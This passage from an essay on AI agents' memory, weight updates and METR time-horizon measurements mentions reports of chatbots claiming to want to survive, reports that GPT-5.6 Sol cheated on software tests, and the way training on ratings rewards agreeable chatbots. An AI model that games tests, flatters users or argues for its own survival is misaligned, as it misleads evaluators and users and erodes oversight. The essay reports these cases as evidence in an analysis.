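The essay presents changes in an agent's values as a greater concern. For example, an agent might conclude that some AI systems count as people and store this as a belief. Its instruction to be helpful and honest towards people would be unchanged, but would now cover those systems too. The argument is plausible, but the essay offers no measurements to support it. The essay mentions reports of chatbots claiming to be self-aware and to want to survive, but is not based on a close examination of those reports.

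Weight updates could adapt a model's defaults to a user without taking up space in the context. They are harder to inspect and undo than written notes, because a wrong lesson is spread across the weights and can't be found and deleted like a sentence. Fine-tuning has also sometimes made models lose older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, though the essay describes it as nearly solved. Oxford AIGI warns that tests from before release would no longer describe the model in use.

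Cost is another obstacle. A commenter on the essay doubts that OpenAI fine-tunes a model for each user, because a personal model would have to stay on particular machines, which would make it harder for the company to send requests to whichever machine is idle.

### Longer tasks as evidence

METR's measurements give a rough idea of the combined effect of these methods and better models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and estimates each agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That version's time horizon was at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol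 cheats on software tests*.

In March 2026, between these two publications, METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering its recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. That change is small compared with the more than 270-fold increase in horizon. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, an agent with GPT-4's horizon would have almost no chance of finishing a 16-hour task. Agents now leave far fewer errors uncorrected at the end of a task, but the horizon alone doesn't show whether they make fewer errors or recover from more of them.

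The latest values are much less certain than the overall rise. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

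In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update that includes much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal's article says the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, while *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

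METR's results for GPT-5 also suggest that chance errors are not the main reason for failure. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Success therefore depended heavily on the task, as in the earlier example of easy and hard questions.

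There is a similar pattern in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents complete real research tasks at the company.

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the tasks in the second row take twice as long on average, a constant risk per hour would predict 21% for October, not 35%. Success therefore falls more slowly with length than LeCun's formula implies. The type of work also makes a large difference. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for running models.

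### Conversations without a test

OpenAI's agents completed just under half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, far short of the working week that METR's newest figure suggests. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is probably partly because METR's older tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. METR found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such benchmarks favour clear-cut problems and that their gap with real work is widening.

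In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: none of the tasks in the original suite involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. Recovery is easier when a failed attempt has no consequences. The tasks also have no user who changes their mind or adopts the model's suggestions. METR's results are therefore evidence about agents that continue their own work, and they leave out how a user and a model influence each other.

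All of the most successful methods described above need some way to recognise a right answer. When the physiotherapist writes "biweekly" without defining it, 80% of a model's answers might wrongly assume it means every two weeks. If an answer must lead by three votes to win, the wrong reading wins 98.5% of the time. Voting makes the error more likely here because the wrong answers all rest on the same assumption about what people usually mean.

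Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which replies to reward. Users' ratings can substitute for a test, but people tend to rate agreeable chatbots more highly, so training on ratings can strengthen the loop between user and model. Another model can judge the replies, but it may share the first model's assumptions.

METR's update includes some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks still had a fixed assignment, and experts could judge the results afterwards.

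In many conversations, nobody can judge a reply when it appears. A rater who read only the conversation about Dan might have found the chatbot's replies sympathetic and reasonable, because the rater would not have known about his holiday, which only the user could have mentioned.
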